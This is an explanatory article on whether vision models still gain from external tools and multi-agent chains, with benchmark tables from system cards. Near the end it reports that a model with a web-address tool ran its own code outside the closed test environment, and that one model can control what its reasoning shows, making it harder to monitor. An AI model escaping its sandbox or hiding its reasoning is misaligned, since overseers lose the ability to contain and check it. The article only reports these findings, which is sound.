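| Test | Answers only (%) | With explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions with several steps) | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| TallyQA (complex counting) | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| MMBench (mixed skills) | 75.0 | 76.2 |
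| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| POPE (is the object there?) | 88.9 | 88.8 |

Across all ten scores in this comparison, the average gain is 0.7 points for PaLI-X and 0.5 for PaLI-3. The improvement is consistent but small, so most of the models' strength must come from elsewhere.

The trained model was also much more accurate than the programs. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because they could use the right answers to pick the best of five programs. That seems to be part of the reason, but the comparison is also uneven. PaLI-X was one of the tools in those programs, and it was then trained on thousands of labelled answers of the kind in the test, while the programs received no training.

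The results on Hateful Memes, a test of recognising hateful pictures with captions, separate these influences better. When neither system had labelled memes to learn from, PaLI-X got 61.4% right, and a program that described the picture, read its text and passed both to PaLM-2 got 69.7%. With 8,500 labelled memes, PaLI-X reached 77.6% from the labels alone and 80.8% with explanations added. In one case the program classified a meme correctly but didn't mention the Black people in the picture, because its description had left them out, while the trained model's explanation included them.

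After training, the model answers in a single pass and needs no tools. However, it cannot benefit from a better object detector until someone generates new explanations and trains it again. It must also be large enough to store the knowledge it needs. On questions that need outside knowledge, PaLI-3 scored 57.5%, compared with 64.6% for PaLI-X, and Hu and colleagues suspect that PaLI-3's language model is too small to hold the necessary facts.

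### What the leading models do by themselves

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements in the company's November models. Fable 5.2 takes in text and images but produces only text, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra at a Glance* lists the same inputs and output for the model OpenAI released in September, which OpenAI replaced as its top model in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Google's newest model also accepts audio, video and PDF files, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, though Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presents it mainly as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis.

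A model like GPT-6 Astra can do three of the six tasks in HuggingGPT's plan for the boy's photograph without help. It can classify the new picture, find the objects in it and describe it. It may not need the pose detector either, if the image generator accepts the original photograph. But it can't draw the girl or read the caption aloud, so those two tasks would still go to other models. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists image generation among the tools that the model can call, along with web search, file search, a code interpreter and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers.

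Small open models can now do much of the same work. Google's Hugging Face model card for Gemma 4 lists object detection, handwriting recognition and chart reading, each of which once needed its own model. Gemma 4 is also trained to call tools. HuggingGPT's prompt had to show ChatGPT the format of a plan, but Gemma 4 has special tokens that mark the start and end of a tool call. Developers no longer have to explain those boundaries in the prompt, according to a guide from Keras, a neural network library.

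Some models can also operate software that has no tool description by reading screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This makes any program with a screen a plug-and-play tool, but it is slow when a single call could do the same thing in a second.

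### How much tools add when the model can see

The clearest evidence comes from running the same model on the same pictures with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports three such tests. Chartography has 100 tasks about specialised charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. In BenchCAD, the model is shown several views of a three-dimensional part and writes a program that produces it. The score is the volume that the model's part and the correct part share, divided by the volume that the two cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. GDP.pdf has 100 questions about long professional documents.

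| Test | Tools | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (%) | No | 29.6 | 36.6 | 42.6 |
| Chartography (%) | Yes | 83.0 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| BenchCAD (0 to 1) | No | 0.366 | 0.376 | 0.437 |
| BenchCAD (0 to 1) | Yes | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf (%) | No | 83.4 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| GDP.pdf (%) | Yes | 85.5 | 87.1 | 85.1 |

Each comparison used the same model, questions, grading and effort setting, and Anthropic averaged the scores over five runs. The amount of work differed, because a model with tools can take many more steps. Still, Anthropic found that having Claude crop and analyse images with code can be much more cost-effective than letting it think for longer, so extra work alone probably doesn't explain the gains on charts.

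Unlike Chameleon's tools, these don't include a captioner to describe the picture. Claude gets a cropping tool and a computer with the image file and standard software. If it crops a chart, it examines the enlarged part itself. The Python program is still in the chain and has become more useful. In BenchCAD, for example, Claude can build a part, look at it and correct the program.

Tools made little difference to Fable 5.1's performance on GDP.pdf, where the questions mostly require combining information from different pages of a document. Measuring a picture more accurately doesn't help much with that.

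On Chartography, tools were as useful to the best of three models as to the worst, removing 76% of Opus 5's errors, 75% of Fable 5's and 76% of Fable 5.1's. A common argument against chains is that their benefit shrinks as models improve. Measured in points it did shrink, from 53.4 for Opus 5 to 47.6 for Fable 5 and 43.6 for Fable 5.1, but the better models also had fewer errors left to correct.

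The pattern isn't the same everywhere. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 (from 49.8% to 57.9%) and 5.5 for the stronger Mythos 5 (from 59.0% to 64.5%), according to Anthropic's figures as collected on jc-aiwiki's page *claude fable 5 mythos 5*. Tools therefore cut Opus 4.8's errors by 16% and Mythos 5's by 13%. The Conductor's lead over its best single model shrank much more when the models could reason at length. Tools seem to stay most useful when they do something the model can't do by thinking, such as enlarging a corner of a chart.

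Using tools more often doesn't guarantee a better answer. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) is an independent test with 161 questions about scientific images, in which every model can run code and inspect the images. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, answering 103 questions correctly on all three attempts (64%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. More intelligent models tended to make fewer calls. The test included no run without tools, so it can't show how much the tools helped.

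### What stays outside the weights

Some information can't be in a model's weights, however well its developers train it. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, but its training data ends in June, so it needs a search tool for anything that happened later. A company's customer records change every day, and few companies would want them in the weights of a model that others use. With a tool, the model can look up a new record as soon as someone saves it.

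Exact calculation is a weaker reason to use separate tools than it was in 2023, because models are now much better at arithmetic, but a program is still safer for adding up 5,000 rows of a table. The case for specialised scientific models is stronger. In the OctoTools experiments, GPT-4o could already process the tissue images, but it did much better with a classifier made for them. A newer general model might close that gap, but it may not be able to replace every instrument and database in a library like ToolUniverse, because some of them measure or store things that no model could work out.

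Cost is another reason to divide the work. At its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most expensive of 73 models on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. It cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. On VIALS-AA, the most expensive model cost nearly 100 times as much per task as the cheapest. A system can save a lot of money by sending easy questions to a cheap model, as ToolOrchestra did, but only if it can identify which questions are easy.

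A chain also leaves a record of its steps, so a reader can trace an error like Chameleon's wrong answer about Oliver's money to a single tool. A single model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. Hu and colleagues trained their model to give answers and explanations in response to separate instructions, so it can answer without explaining. People who checked its explanations found 87.2% of them factually correct. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 is among the best it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

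Tool calls are easier to inspect, but they also carry risks. While preparing Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for opening any web address could use outside services to run its own code beyond the closed test environment. The company then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

### One model directing several others

Current products have also returned to using a planner that delegates work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable* describes projects that last for days, in which the model plans the stages, delegates to sub-agents and checks its own work. Claude Opus 5 does this without being told to delegate, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

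HuggingGPT needed other models because ChatGPT couldn't see or draw. A team of agents can consist entirely of copies of one model, with the advantage that they can work in parallel. Anthropic tested such teams on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program's source code from the finished program and its documentation. It compared a single agent with a team of five equal agents and with a lead agent that could create any number of subagents.

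The team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent took. The lead agent with subagents was less of a speedup but ended with the highest score. Both used more tokens than the single agent. The time savings are a change from earlier chains of models, which have usually been slower than one model.

All three versions used the same model, 166 tasks and hidden tests, with a limit of a million tokens per agent. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts at fixed speeds, plus the measured running time of the tools, so that server load wouldn't distort the comparison. But because the limit applied to each agent, five agents could use five million tokens between them, and the higher final score with subagents may come partly from doing more work.

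On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, jc-aiwiki's table shows that the gain from using several agents instead of one grew as the model improved. The gain was 4.2 points with Opus 4.8 (from 84.3% to 88.5%) and 5.3 points with the newer Claude 5 model (from 88.0% to 93.3%).

Bringing back a planner also brings back the text interface. A subagent on ProgramBench receives the lead agent's instructions but not the original task, so a requirement the lead omits is as hard to recover as a price missing from a caption.

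Safety measures can also add models to the chain. With Opus 5, a small detector reads the model's internal numbers on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model for review. If the exchange looks like a cybersecurity risk, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the ProgramBench experiment, Opus 5 stood in for Fable 5.1 in a similar way. It handled less than 1% of the turns, but at least one turn in 72% of the runs, so some of the "single-agent" results probably came from two models.
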